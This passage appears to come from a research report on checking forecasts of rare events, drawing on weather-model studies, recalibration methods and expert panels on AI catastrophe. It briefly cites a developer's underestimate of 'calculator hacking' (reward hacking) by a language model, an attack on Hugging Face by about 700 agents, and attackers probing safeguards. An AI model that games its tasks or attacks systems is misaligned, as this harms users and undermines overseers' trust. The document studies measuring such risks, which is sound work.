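Tail calibration is defined in the limit of ever higher thresholds, but researchers can check it only at thresholds that some outcomes have exceeded. As when fitting a tail, a low threshold includes fairly ordinary outcomes, while a high one leaves few to count. Hannaoui notes in *A Primer on Tail Calibration* that about n(1 − p) of n outcomes lie above a threshold at the p-th quantile. A record of 1,000 outcomes therefore has about ten above the 99th percentile.

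The table shows how much we can learn from a given number of exceedances, assuming that outcomes are independent and that the exceedance count equals the forecast count. The last column gives the 95th percentile of the gap between the distribution of a calibrated forecaster's excess PITs and a uniform distribution.

| Exceedances | 95% interval for the occurrence ratio | Gap in severity explained by chance |
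|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.48 to 1.84 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.81 to 1.22 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 0.94 to 1.06 | 0.04 |

With ten exceedances, a forecaster whose probabilities are half what they should be could easily pass.

Checking severity at a moderate threshold can give an early warning. For the normal forecast at the start of this section, the occurrence ratio at two standard deviations is 0.89, which suggests that the forecast slightly overestimates the risk. But 40% of the excesses above that threshold lie beyond the 90th percentile of the forecast's distribution of excesses. A thousand outcomes would include about 20 above two standard deviations, enough to notice the problem, but only one or two above five.

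This works because the t-distribution's tail already differs from the normal one at two standard deviations. In the mixture with a 0.1% share of the t-distribution, the error is negligible at that point and appears only much further out. Tail diagnostics therefore share the difficulty that Brehmer and Strokorb found with scores, since no finite record can confirm a tail beyond its largest outcomes. Unlike scores, they show whether the extremes were too frequent, too severe or both. Wessel and colleagues define tail calibration at a fixed threshold, which is all that anyone can test in practice. Plotting the results for a series of rising thresholds is useful because a ratio that drifts steadily away from 1 suggests worse errors beyond the data.

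Researchers should also fix the thresholds before they look at the outcomes. A single threshold may be unsuitable when conditions vary, since a temperature that is ordinary in Seville would be extreme in Oslo. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* uses a separate threshold for each location, month and time of day, based on the climate between 1979 and 2017. The evaluated forecasts are for 2022, so their outcomes did not affect what counted as extreme.

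### From weather to AI harms

These studies apply tail calibration to rain, wind and heat, not to harm caused by AI systems. One part of the method, the occurrence ratio, is easy to apply to AI behaviour that either occurs or does not. It is the observed count divided by the forecast count. For example, OpenAI's forecast of calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 had an occurrence ratio of 21.

To apply the severity condition, researchers need a measured magnitude and a forecast distribution for it. The extrapolations by Jones and colleagues nearly meet this requirement, because the fitted line implies how far the elicitation probabilities of the riskiest queries should lie above a threshold. With 90,000 deployment queries and a threshold at the top 0.1%, about 90 queries would exceed the threshold, and researchers could compare the amounts by which they exceed it with those the line implies.

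To check calibration for harm outside the laboratory, a developer would have to forecast quantities such as the money lost or the number of computers affected in an incident, and record every incident above a stated size. There are still too few serious incidents for this. Checking forecasts of severity takes dozens of incidents above that size, and the attack on Hugging Face by about 700 agents would count as only one.

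## Do AI weather models stay reliable in record-breaking conditions?

Extreme weather forecasts can be checked against many more outcomes than forecasts of AI incidents, because meteorologists forecast and measure the weather across the globe every day, and local records fall often. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) divided the land outside Antarctica into 244,450 grid cells. They counted a record whenever the temperature or wind in a cell went beyond every value for the same calendar month between 1979 and 2017. In 2020 alone, they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. There were far fewer independent events than records, because one heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells.

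*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 73 peer-reviewed comparisons and reports that AI models now match or beat physics-based ones on most headline scores. Those scores mostly reflect ordinary weather. Record-breaking events test whether the forecasts stay reliable when conditions go beyond the training data.

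### Why training smooths out extremes

A learned weather model is a neural network that predicts the state of the atmosphere 6 or 12 hours ahead. To forecast several days ahead, meteorologists feed each prediction back in as the next starting point. Developers usually train the network on ERA5, a reanalysis from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). A reanalysis reconstructs past weather by combining observations with a physics-based model. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) notes that AI has not made physics-based models redundant, because they also generally provide the starting conditions for new AI forecasts.

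Many developers train their models to minimise the average squared error, which favours forecasting the mean of the possible outcomes. Suppose that in five days a city will be either 32°C or 40°C, with equal probability. A forecast of 36°C is always wrong by 4 degrees, so its squared error is 16. A forecast of 40°C is right half the time and wrong by 8 degrees otherwise, so its average squared error is 32. Training therefore favours 36°C, a temperature that will not occur. If the city's record is 38°C, this forecast does not show the 50% chance of breaking it.

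An ensemble would keep both outcomes. About half its members would be at 40°C, and the share of members above 38°C is the stated probability of a record. (With 50 members, the smallest probability above zero is 2%, so a raw ensemble cannot express a chance of one in a thousand.)

A single forecast can miss an extreme event or understate its size. An ensemble can also give the event the wrong probability. Researchers cannot measure this error in models that do not output probabilities.

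### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang and colleagues compared three AI models that make single forecasts, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. Across all weather in 2020, most of the AI models had smaller errors than HRES. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, however, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time (the time between forecast and outcome), and its advantage was greatest in the first few days.

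In the study, the AI models predicted fewer records than occurred, while HRES predicted about the right number. The AI models also understated the size of the records, and the error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken. The results for 2018 were similar. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation, as if their forecasts had a soft limit near the most extreme value in the training data.

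Smoothing could produce much of this pattern without any such limit. As in the example, forecasts of the mean exceed a record too rarely. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the record* that even a perfect forecast of the mean can underestimate outcomes by more as researchers select more extreme ones. Suppose temperatures follow a normal distribution and the forecast accounts for 90% of their variance. On average, the forecast is then 0.3 degrees too low when the outcome is 3 degrees above average, and 1 degree too low when the outcome is 10 degrees above average.

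However, smoothing does not explain why HRES had smaller errors on the records. In the example, a single physics-based run would forecast either 32°C or 40°C. If it is based on no better information than the mean forecast, its average squared error on the days that reach 40°C is 32, compared with 16 for the mean forecast, so HRES must have had some other advantage. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* reports that HRES was above the average of ECMWF's ensemble in more than 80% of record cases, whereas an ordinary member of a calibrated ensemble would be above its ensemble's average about half the time.

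HRES's advantage may come partly from being scored against different data. Zhang and colleagues selected the records from ERA5 and measured the AI models' errors against it. They measured HRES's errors against ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate of current weather from which each HRES forecast starts. This is common practice, but the operational analysis was slightly less extreme than ERA5 at those heat and cold records, which gave HRES an easier target.

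Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 with the same reference for every model. In two-day forecasts, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES on heat and cold records when the reference was ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when the reference was the operational analysis. For wind records, HRES had smaller errors with either reference. The evidence that AI models understate records more than HRES does is therefore much stronger for wind than for temperature.

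Zhang and colleagues also ran a test that used the operational analysis as the reference for all models, and HRES again did better. The test included a version of GraphCast that its developers had fine-tuned on data from 2016 to 2021. Those data include 2020, so the model's errors on that year's records cannot be due only to a lack of such weather in training.

### Removing the strongest cyclones

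A more direct way to test extrapolation is to control what the training data contain. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, trained the AI model FourCastNet on five versions of ERA5 for 1979–2015:

- the full data;
- the data without any sample in which sea-level pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hPa, which removed tropical cyclones of roughly Category 3 to 5 and a quarter of all samples;
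- a control version that was missing just as many samples, chosen at random from those without such cyclones;
- two versions without the strong cyclones of a single region, either the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic.

They trained five models on each version and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones, the strongest class, from 2018 to 2023. They also used 51 variants of the starting conditions for each storm.

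The models trained on the full or control dataset forecast the storms fairly well, though somewhat too weak. The models trained without strong cyclones forecast pressures that barely fell below 980 hPa, whereas the real storms fell below 970 hPa (lower pressure means a stronger storm). When a forecast started from a storm already stronger than any tropical cyclone left in their training data, these models predicted that it would weaken. All their forecasts for Hurricane Lee in 2023 stayed above 980 hPa, so their agreement was misleading.

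Smoothing cannot explain the difference because all the models had the same training objective, and the control version rules out the smaller amount of training data. This is stronger evidence of failed extrapolation than the comparison on records, although it covers only one older model and one kind of extreme. The training data also had a wide gap, lacking Category 3 and 4 storms as well as Category 5. Yet the models trained without strong cyclones forecast global weather and cyclone tracks about as well as the others, so their average scores did not reveal the problem.

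Models did much better when their training data lacked strong cyclones in only one ocean. On 3 of 13 storms in the Western Pacific, they performed about as well as models trained on the full data. Training on strong cyclones outside the tropics did not help, even though their pressure was just as low. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the different physical processes that drive those storms. Zhang and colleagues cite a similar case of transfer, in which GraphCast forecast Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall well, perhaps because comparable storms had occurred in other regions. A model trained on global data may therefore have already seen events similar to a local record.

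*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes a more successful test with withheld storms. The researchers removed the 96 most extreme storm windows, including Hurricane Harvey, from a rainfall generator's training data, and the generator still produced storms beyond the boundary they had set. However, they gave the generator each storm's initial rainfall and set it to an extreme-storm regime, so the test shows that it can produce such storms, but not that it would give them the right probability.

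### Ensembles beyond the record

Messori and colleagues conclude that physics-based models still outperform AI models on record-breaking events. Their formal review excludes preprints, though, and newer evaluations of AI ensembles found the opposite for temperature.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* compares two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast, with ECMWF's 50-member physics-based ensemble. The table gives the paper's results for record heat over land in 2022. The scores and the ratio are for forecasts three days ahead.

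| Measure | Physics-based ensemble | WeatherNext 2 | GenCast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records above every member (operational analysis) | 39–45% | 9–17% | 11–21% |
| Records above every member (weather stations) | 62–63% | 50–52% | 50–52% |
| Observed records / forecast records (operational analysis) | 1.48 | 0.97 | about 0.95 |
| Improvement in Brier score (operational analysis) | – | 24% | 21% |
| Improvement in Brier score (weather stations) | – | 10% | 7% |

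The AI ensembles missed fewer records, and their probabilities were close to the observed frequencies. Their forecasts of how far temperatures would exceed high thresholds were also well calibrated. This is strong evidence that AI models do not inevitably fail on records. A simple statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's misses to 9–16%, but the corrected ensemble forecast too many records.

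Both AI models were well calibrated against the operational analysis, which their developers had used to fine-tune them. At weather stations, however, about half the records were above every member of the AI ensembles too. Part of the reason may be that a forecast for a grid cell smooths over local differences that a thermometer at one point measures. The calibration in the table may therefore not apply to warnings for a particular town.

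The choice of reference dataset affects even which events count as records. ERA5 contains 622,799 heat records for 2022 and the operational analysis contains 795,818, but only 317,268 are in both. With ERA5 as the reference, the AI ensembles lost most of their advantage, and the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records at midnight UTC.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles against the same physics-based one on heat, cold and wind in 2022. They used a coarser grid and took the records and the outcomes from ERA5. Two days ahead, the AI ensembles improved on the physics-based ensemble's threshold-weighted CRPS at the record level by 18–34% for heat and 34–41% for cold. Ten days ahead, the improvements fell to 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold. For wind two days ahead, three of the AI ensembles were 16–19% better, but the fourth, a small version of GenCast,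 was 29% worse.

An AI model can score better without giving better warnings. Almost all of WeatherNext 2's improvement on heat records two days ahead came from occasions when no record fell. When a record did fall, its CRPS was 3% worse than the physics-based ensemble's. Judging forecasts only when records fall would reward exaggeration, but the result shows that the gain came mainly from fewer or weaker false alarms. The value of that gain depends on the decision being made. Messori and colleagues describe a study of single forecasts in which HRES was more valuable where protection is cheap relative to the losses, because it correctly predicted more extremes, while ECMWF's AI model was more valuable where protection is expensive.

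Forecasts that score well can also give wrong probabilities. Two days ahead, all four AI ensembles scored more than 50% better than the physics-based ensemble for heat at least two local standard deviations beyond the record. But two of them forecast more than twice as many such cases as occurred, and the other two forecast about a third too few. The physics-based ensemble forecast eight times as many as occurred. Only 28 cases occurred, some perhaps in the same heatwave, so these ratios are very uncertain. Van Velthoven and colleagues add that ERA5 thresholds may put the physics-based ensemble at a disadvantage because its model has a slightly different climate.

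### Cyclone tracks and winds

Newer models have improved forecasts of where cyclones go more than forecasts of how strong they become. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) studied 178 tropical cyclones, including 53 from 2025. They compared the 2025 storms with forecasts from ECMWF's ensemble, GenCast and FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2. FGN gave a higher probability density to the storm's actual position than ECMWF's ensemble did for about 90% of the 41 storms they could score, and GenCast did so for 78%.

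This is an improvement for anyone planning an evacuation, but it is weak evidence of extrapolation. Sun and colleagues explain that a cyclone's path depends mostly on large-scale winds that are not themselves rare. Chalumeau and colleagues also mention TCBench, another 2026 benchmark, in which a physics-based ensemble predicted cyclone tracks better than the AI ensembles it covered.

FGN and GenCast both underestimated peak winds at short and medium lead times, while ECMWF's ensemble stayed within 10% of the operational analysis. Both AI models also had calibration errors. The training data may be part of the cause, since ERA5 underestimates cyclone winds and the AI forecasts remained closer to ERA5 even after fine-tuning on the operational analysis. The researchers selected storms already known to have reached hurricane strength, so they could not measure how often the ensembles forecast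 hurricanes that never formed.

### From storms to language models

In these studies an AI model forecasts the weather, whereas a safety evaluation uses a method such as extrapolation or simulated deployment to forecast a language model's behavior. The weather results therefore provide little evidence about whether language models fail more often on unusual queries, but they suggest how to test the forecasting methods.

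Researchers could copy the experiment of Sun and colleagues by removing a whole kind of failure, such as every query that uses role-play, from the data behind a forecast and then checking the forecast on those queries. Splitting queries at random, as Schwarzer and Niekum did, is an easier test because both halves will usually contain the same common tricks. Researchers should also repeat the check with a second grader, since the rankings of weather models on record-breaking events depended on the reference data. Forecasts that share training data may also share errors, so agreement between them is weak reassurance. Zhang and colleagues found that the AI weather models tended to make errors on the same events.

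The encouraging results on transfer are harder to apply to language models. The same physics governs strong cyclones in the Atlantic and the Pacific, and meteorologists could explain why data on storms outside the tropics did not help. There is no comparable theory of which language model failures share a cause, so a developer can't tell in advance whether data on one kind of misuse will help forecast another.

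AI evaluations also have far fewer outcomes to check forecasts against than weather forecasting does. The rarest behaviour that OpenAI tracked in GPT-5.4 occurred too few times to check probabilities separately for different kinds of conversation. Failures change too, because attackers look for queries that get past a developer's safeguards and developers patch the failures they find, whereas storms do not respond to forecasts. A forecasting method that was well calibrated on thousands of last year's failures could therefore be badly wrong about this year's.

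## Can post-processing correct forecasts of rare and extreme events?

Post-processing corrects new forecasts by learning from earlier forecasts and their outcomes. Most of those outcomes are ordinary, so a correction's effect on forecasts of rare events depends on how it extrapolates beyond the data it learned from. In the study of record heat, a simple correction reduced the number of records that ECMWF's ensemble missed but made it forecast too many.

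### Logistic scaling

The best-known correction for yes-or-no forecasts is logistic scaling, which John Platt published in 1999. Forecasters usually apply it to the logarithm of the odds. If p is the stated probability and p′ the corrected one, then

ln(p′/(1 − p′)) = A × ln(p/(1 − p)) + B.

Researchers choose the slope A and the intercept B that give the best log score on past questions. A slope above 1 moves forecasts away from 50%, which helps if they were underconfident, while a slope below 1 moves them towards 50%, which helps if they were overconfident. The table shows the effect of two slopes when B is zero.

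| Stated probability | Slope 1.5 | Slope 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 27% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 630 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a billion | 1 in 16,000 |

Both slopes make modest changes to a forecast of 20%, but they change a forecast of one in a million by factors of 1,000 and 63. The data used to estimate the slope may contain no forecasts near one in a million. Even if the same slope held at every probability, small errors in estimating it would matter. If the slope's standard error is 0.1, an error of that size changes the corrected odds by 15% for a forecast of 20%, by a factor of 2.5 for 1 in 10,000, and by a factor of 4 for one in a million.

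Checking the slope in the tail takes a lot of data. If a correction turns 1 in 10,000 into 1 in 1,000,000, the rule of three implies that we would need about 30,000 such forecasts without an event to reject the original probability. Logistic scaling can therefore correct rare-event forecasts only with evidence that the slope stays the same in the tail. Without that evidence, leaving the slope at 1 and adjusting only the intercept is safer, because an error in the intercept changes all small probabilities by the same factor.

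Some researchers apply the formula to the stated probability itself instead of its log odds, so that ln(p′/(1 − p′)) = Ap + B. With A = 4 and B = −3, a forecast of 20% becomes 10%, while forecasts of 1 in 10,000 and one in a million both become 4.7%. No corrected forecast can be lower than that, so this version erases all differences in the tail.

### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression sorts past forecasts from lowest to highest and fits the non-decreasing step function closest to the outcomes, without assuming a formula. The height of each step is the share of events among the forecasts it covers.

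If none of the lowest forecasts preceded an event, the lowest step is zero. A forecaster who has given a thousand probabilities below 1% and seen no events would have every similar forecast corrected to 0%, and would receive an infinite log penalty the first time such an event happened. One event among the thousand would not reliably solve the problem, because the result depends on which forecast it followed. The method would pool all thousand into a step of at least 0.1% if the event followed the lowest forecast, but would still correct the other 999 to zero if it followed the highest.

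Isotonic regression therefore cannot correct forecasts of events rarer than those in its data. A simple fix is to apply Jeffreys' prior to each step. For a step with no events in 1,000 forecasts, this raises the estimated probability from zero to about 1 in 2,000, but every forecast on the step still gets the same probability.

### Beta-Bernoulli calibration

A newer method also uses the text of the question. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to read a question and another model's forecast, then return a distribution over the event's probability as a mixture of five Beta distributions. The mixture's mean is the corrected forecast, and its variance measures the forecast's uncertainty.

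The model cannot learn this variance from outcomes alone. Beta(3, 2) is much wider than Beta(30, 20), but both have a mean of 60%, so they get the same log score on a single outcome. Dai and colleagues therefore also trained the model to match the spread of human forecasts on each question. They trained it on 7,824 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Polymarket and tested it on 1,614 later ones. They then tried all the corrections, without refitting, on 3,208 questions from another site, Kalshi. The table gives the expected calibration error (lower is better) for forecasts by two open models.

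| Forecasts | Uncorrected | Logistic scaling | Isotonic | Beta-Bernoulli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, original sites | 0.111 | 0.079 | 0.040 | 0.046 |
| Qwen3-32B, Kalshi | 0.097 | 0.148 | 0.141 | 0.059 |
| Qwen3-8B, original sites | 0.164 | 0.094 | 0.054 | 0.050 |
| Qwen3-8B, Kalshi | 0.116 | 0.146 | 0.152 | 0.061 |

On the original sites, isotonic regression did about as well as the new method. On Kalshi, both older corrections, isotonic regression and logistic scaling, left the forecasts worse calibrated than no correction, likely because the base rate changed. On the original sites, 83% of test questions resolved "No", and forecasts after logistic scaling were right about 83% of the time, no better than always answering "No". On Kalshi, they were right only about 60% of the time, which suggests that far more questions resolved "Yes". A correction fitted to lower forecasts on the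 original sites would then have lowered them too much on Kalshi. The new method probably did better because it could adjust to each question.

These results provide almost no evidence about rare events. The calibration error puts all forecasts below 10% in one bin. The Metaculus forecasts in the training data came as histograms with 100 bins, so 0.5% and 0.001% fell in the same bin. Dai and colleagues also tested lowering every human forecast in the training data by 10 percentage points, a shift far larger than any probability in the tail. With Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts, the calibration error fell slightly, from 0.036 to 0.030, so it cannot be used to check whether a forecast of 1 in 10,000 is right.

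### Test sets with extra failures

Developers often fill a test set with failures so that they have enough to study. Suppose a classifier estimates the probability that a conversation contains a failure, and its estimates are well calibrated on a test set where 10% of conversations do. In production, the share is 0.01%. By Bayes' rule, the correction is

odds in production = odds in test × (base odds in production / base odds in test).

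The base odds are 1 to 9 in the test and 1 to 9,999 in production, so all odds shrink by a factor of about 1,100.

| Estimate on the test set | Corrected for production |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.09% |
| 90% | 0.8% |
| 99% | 8% |
| 99.9% | 47% |

The classifier has to be very well calibrated near 100%, because the gap between 99% and 99.9% becomes a gap between 8% and 47%.

This correction is exact if the test and production differ only in their proportions of failures and harmless conversations, with each kind resembling its counterpart. Test designers often break this condition by choosing harmless conversations that look dangerous. If these conversations get estimates of around 50% ten times as often as harmless production conversations do, a production conversation with that estimate has a true failure probability of 0.9%, ten times the corrected figure.

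The formula spreads a known failure rate over individual conversations, so it also needs the production base rate, which developers often don't know. If a developer assumes a rate of 0.01% and the true rate is 0.03%, every small corrected probability will be three times too low. Developers who use stratified sampling on real traffic don't need the assumption about resemblance, because they know how heavily they oversampled each group.

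Giving extreme outcomes extra weight in training causes a similar distortion. *Tail-Aware Density Forecasting of Locally Explosive Time Series* (2026) explains that a model trained this way overestimates the probability of extremes for all inputs, and recalibrates the model afterwards on a separate dataset.

### Correcting estimated failure rates

Wu and Hilton's fitted curve, ax^c + b, is also a form of post-processing. The logarithm of ax^c is ln a + c ln x, and for small probabilities the log odds are practically the same as the log probability. The ax^c term is therefore practically logistic scaling with slope c and intercept ln a, and b adds a floor.

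Wu and Hilton chose separate constants for each method and each kind of input. To check for overfitting, they left out one token at a time, fitted the curve to the rest and scored it on the omitted token. This check shows that the curve did not merely fit noise, but each fit used the true rates of all the other tokens.

The floor helps a method more than it might seem to. It changes every estimate of zero to b, and under the Itakura-Saito loss the best single estimate for a group of tokens is their average true rate. So when a method estimates zero for many tokens, the fit replaces those zeros with roughly the tokens' average true rate. Parulekar and Liu object that no developer would have this information.

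A developer could fit the curve's constants to failures common enough to count and then apply the curve to rarer ones. This would work if a method's errors stayed the same as failures became rarer, but Quadratic Logit Decomposition overestimated the probabilities of the rarest tokens the most.

Another option is to learn the correction from earlier releases, whose production rates are known, but the cause of the error can disappear between releases. OpenAI says it has fixed the suspected cause of its 21-fold underestimate of calculator hacking, so multiplying the next forecast by 21 would probably make it far too high. The curve was useful for comparing methods on a benchmark, but nobody has shown that it can correct a forecast whose outcome is still unknown.

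### Distributional regression

For magnitudes such as wind speed, a correction must produce a whole distribution. Meteorologists commonly use distributional regression, in which the parameters of a chosen distribution depend on the ensemble forecast. For wind, the simplest version uses a normal distribution cut off at zero. Its location and scale are linear functions of inputs such as the ensemble's mean and standard deviation. Meteorologists choose the coefficients that minimise the average CRPS over past forecasts.

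Unlike the raw ensemble, the corrected forecast can give a positive probability to winds above every ensemble member. However, its coefficients mostly reflect ordinary days, and the chosen family of distributions determines how quickly the probabilities fall at more extreme wind speeds. Suppose the corrected forecast is a normal distribution with a mean of 8 m/s and a standard deviation of 2 m/s. We could keep this distribution up to 12 m/s and replace the part above with a generalized Pareto tail. All three tails in the table have the same average excess over 12 m/s.

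| Tail above 12 m/s | Chance of more than 12 m/s | Chance of more than 16 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.3% | 1 in 32,000 |
| Exponential (ξ = 0) | 2.3% | 1 in 9,300 |
| Power law (ξ = 0.2) | 2.3% | 1 in 3,100 |

Using a different family of distributions can help a great deal, as the extreme value distribution did in Allen and colleagues' study of central European rain. But ξ is hard to choose, because a few dozen extreme outcomes are too few to tell whether it is 0 or 0.2. Distributional regression can therefore correct forecasts of extremes if the family has the right kind of tail, but good scores on ordinary days do not show that the tail is right.

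### Training for the tail: UK wind speeds

Researchers can change what the correction is trained to minimise instead of changing the distribution family. Wessel and colleagues tested this on three-day wind speed forecasts from the UK Met Office's global ensemble at 124 weather stations. They trained their corrections on data from April 2019 to December 2020 and tested them on the following 15 months. They counted winds above 12.5 m/s, roughly the highest 2.5%, as extreme.

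They compared three kinds of correction:

- Ensemble model output statistics (EMOS) is the linear method described above.
- A distributional regression network also uses a truncated normal distribution, but a neural network chooses its location and scale.
- A conditional generative model assumes no family and produces 250 possible wind speeds for each forecast.

After ordinary training with the CRPS, none of the methods was reliably calibrated above the threshold. The EMOS forecasts looked well calibrated on the standard PIT check, but their tail was too light. The researchers trained the network 100 times, changing only the random elements. All 100 versions had similar CRPS values and good overall calibration, but some were reasonably calibrated in the tail and others were severely miscalibrated. All 100 versions of the more flexible generative model were miscalibrated in the tail.

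Wessel and colleagues then tried two additions to the training objective. One was the threshold-weighted CRPS above 12.5 m/s, multiplied by 5, so errors at thresholds above that speed counted six times as much as errors at lower thresholds. The score remains proper because the extra weight depends on the threshold, not on the outcome.

The other addition was a direct penalty for tail miscalibration. The researchers take the excess PITs of all outcomes above the threshold, multiply them by the occurrence ratio, and sort them. The penalty is the average distance between these values and evenly spaced values from 0 to 1. The occurrence ratio has to be included because, when they penalised only errors in severity, the excess PITs became more even but every other measure they considered became much worse.

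The table shows how much each measure changed on the test data compared with ordinary training. Positive numbers are improvements. The figures for the network and the generative model are averages over 100 versions.

| Method | Addition | Tail calibration | Overall calibration | CRPS | Threshold-weighted CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMOS | Tail penalty | +65% | −187% | −4.8% | −1.2% |
| EMOS | Weighted score | +45% | −14% | −0.1% | +0.1% |
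| Network | Tail penalty | +2% | −16% | −0.1% | −0.7% |
| Network | Weighted score | +49% | +10% | −0.1% | +0.3% |
| Generative model | Tail penalty | +57% | −42% | −1.0% | −2.0% |
| Generative model | Weighted score | +49% | +1% | −0.2% | +0.4% |

The worst figure, −187%, represents a small absolute change, which is a large percentage because the EMOS forecasts started with good overall calibration. The gain in tail calibration was larger in absolute terms. The weighted score still seems the better default, because it improved tail calibration by 45% to 49% for all three methods and barely worsened CRPS. The tail penalty improved tail calibration more for EMOS and the generative model, but it made forecasts less accurate even above 12.5 m/s (last column). A penalty for miscalibration doesn't reward informative forecasts, so training can reduce the penalty by making forecasts vaguer.

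The tail penalty barely helped the network on average, because it helped the versions with poor tails but slightly harmed some that were already good. Both additions made the 100 versions much more alike in the tail, which is useful to a weather service that will use only one of them.

Wessel and colleagues also tried penalising overall miscalibration, which the standard check measures. For the network, this improved overall calibration by 41% but worsened tail calibration by 59%.

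A simulation in the same study shows how this trade-off arises. The researchers mixed two flawed forecasts, one calibrated only overall and the other only in the tail. The mixture with the best log score gave the first forecast 72% of the weight and was calibrated neither overall nor in the tail. As they strengthened the tail penalty, the weight moved entirely to the second forecast. The trade-off disappears if the true distribution is among the options, because it has no miscalibration of either kind and remains the best choice with or without the penalties.

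The wind study shows that training can correct a moderately extreme part of the distribution. A wind of 12.5 m/s is only a strong breeze, and the training period contained at most about 2,000 station-days above it, many from the same storms. According to the study, there was too little data to use higher thresholds. The study also did not test a distribution family with an extreme value tail, so it does not show whether changing the training objective works better than changing the family.

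### Recalibrating the tail afterwards

These additions require retraining, which someone who only receives the forecasts cannot do. In 2025, Allen and colleagues wrote that methods for recalibrating the tail did not yet exist, largely because researchers had no tools to evaluate the results. Wessel and Allen (2026) have since proposed such a method in *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration*.

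They build on a 2018 method by Kuleshov and colleagues for recalibrating whole distributions. Let T(u) be the share of past outcomes with a PIT at or below u, which equals u if the forecasts are calibrated. If 20% of outcomes fell at or below the forecast's 10th percentile, T(0.1) is 0.2, and the correction relabels that point as the 20th percentile. Replacing the forecast CDF F(x) with T(F(x)) makes the PIT values even overall, but does not ensure calibration in the tail.

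Wessel and Allen therefore divide the possible outcomes into intervals, such as winds below and above a threshold, and apply the correction separately to the forecast distribution within each one. They then rescale the probability of each interval so that, on average, it matches how often outcomes fell there. If F_j is the forecast probability of interval j and c_j is its constant, the new probability is

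m_j = c_j F_j / (c_1 F_1 + c_2 F_2 + …).

With two intervals, this multiplies the odds of an extreme by a constant, just like the correction for test sets with extra failures.

In the earlier example, outcomes passed a threshold 1.5 times as often as forecast, and 30% of the excesses, instead of 10%, lay beyond the forecast's 90th percentile for excesses. If a new forecast gives a 2% chance of passing the threshold, rescaling by about 1.5 raises this to 3%. The correction within the interval raises the share of excesses beyond the original 90th percentile from 10% to 30%. The chance of an outcome that severe therefore increases by a factor of about 4.5, from 0.2% to 0.9%, which matches how much past forecasts underestimated such outcomes.

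On standard regression datasets, Wessel and Allen found that their method improved calibration for extreme outcomes compared with the 2018 method and a later variant that adjusts to each forecast, while overall calibration remained competitive. In forecasts of next-day electricity prices, their method made the probabilities of negative prices much more reliable with a negligible loss of accuracy. Unlike a training penalty, the method guarantees calibration within each interval on the data used to fit it. The guarantee does not cover new data or overall calibration across the intervals.

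This is the most direct correction for forecasts of extremes, but it works only where there are outcomes to learn from. More intervals generally improved overall calibration as long as each contained enough data. Nothing in the record determines the shape of T beyond the largest outcome. Extending T from there to 1 in a straight line multiplies the original tail by a constant, so a normal tail remains normal. In the earlier comparison of a normal forecast with a heavier-tailed truth, the forecast probability was too low by a factor of 5 at three standard deviations and 5,600 at five, so no single constant could correct both.

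The same limit applies to an AI failure that nobody has yet observed. Its observed frequency is zero, so matching the forecast to that frequency would mean treating the failure as impossible.

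## How far can human and AI judgement be trusted on rare events?

Nobody can estimate the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by counting past cases, and there are no outcomes to which a post-processing method could be fitted. The available estimates come from the judgement of experts, practised forecasters and, increasingly, language models. All three have track records, but mostly on much more common events.

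### Expert panels on AI catastrophe

In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The participants included AI experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Among other things, they estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The table gives the quartiles of their estimates that the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor report in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.

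| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The medians differ by a factor of eight, but the AI experts disagree even more among themselves, with a factor of 48 between their quartiles. Neither group materially changed the other's views, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments and four months to discuss them, according to Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*.

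FRI later scored the tournament's forecasts on 38 short-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for preferring the superforecasters' lower estimates, which is that trained forecasters usually outperform specialists. Experts and superforecasters also both underestimated AI progress. That might mean they underestimated the danger too, but only if faster progress makes a catastrophe more likely.

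The extinction estimates predate GPT-4, so similar panels might give different estimates now. FRI has since started a recurring survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Its fifth wave, from February 2026, included a question about when AI would beat superforecasters on FRI's own benchmark. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, discusses that wave in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). Such a question will have an answer within years, but a forecast of extinction can never be scored if extinction happens.

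### How the answer format changes the number

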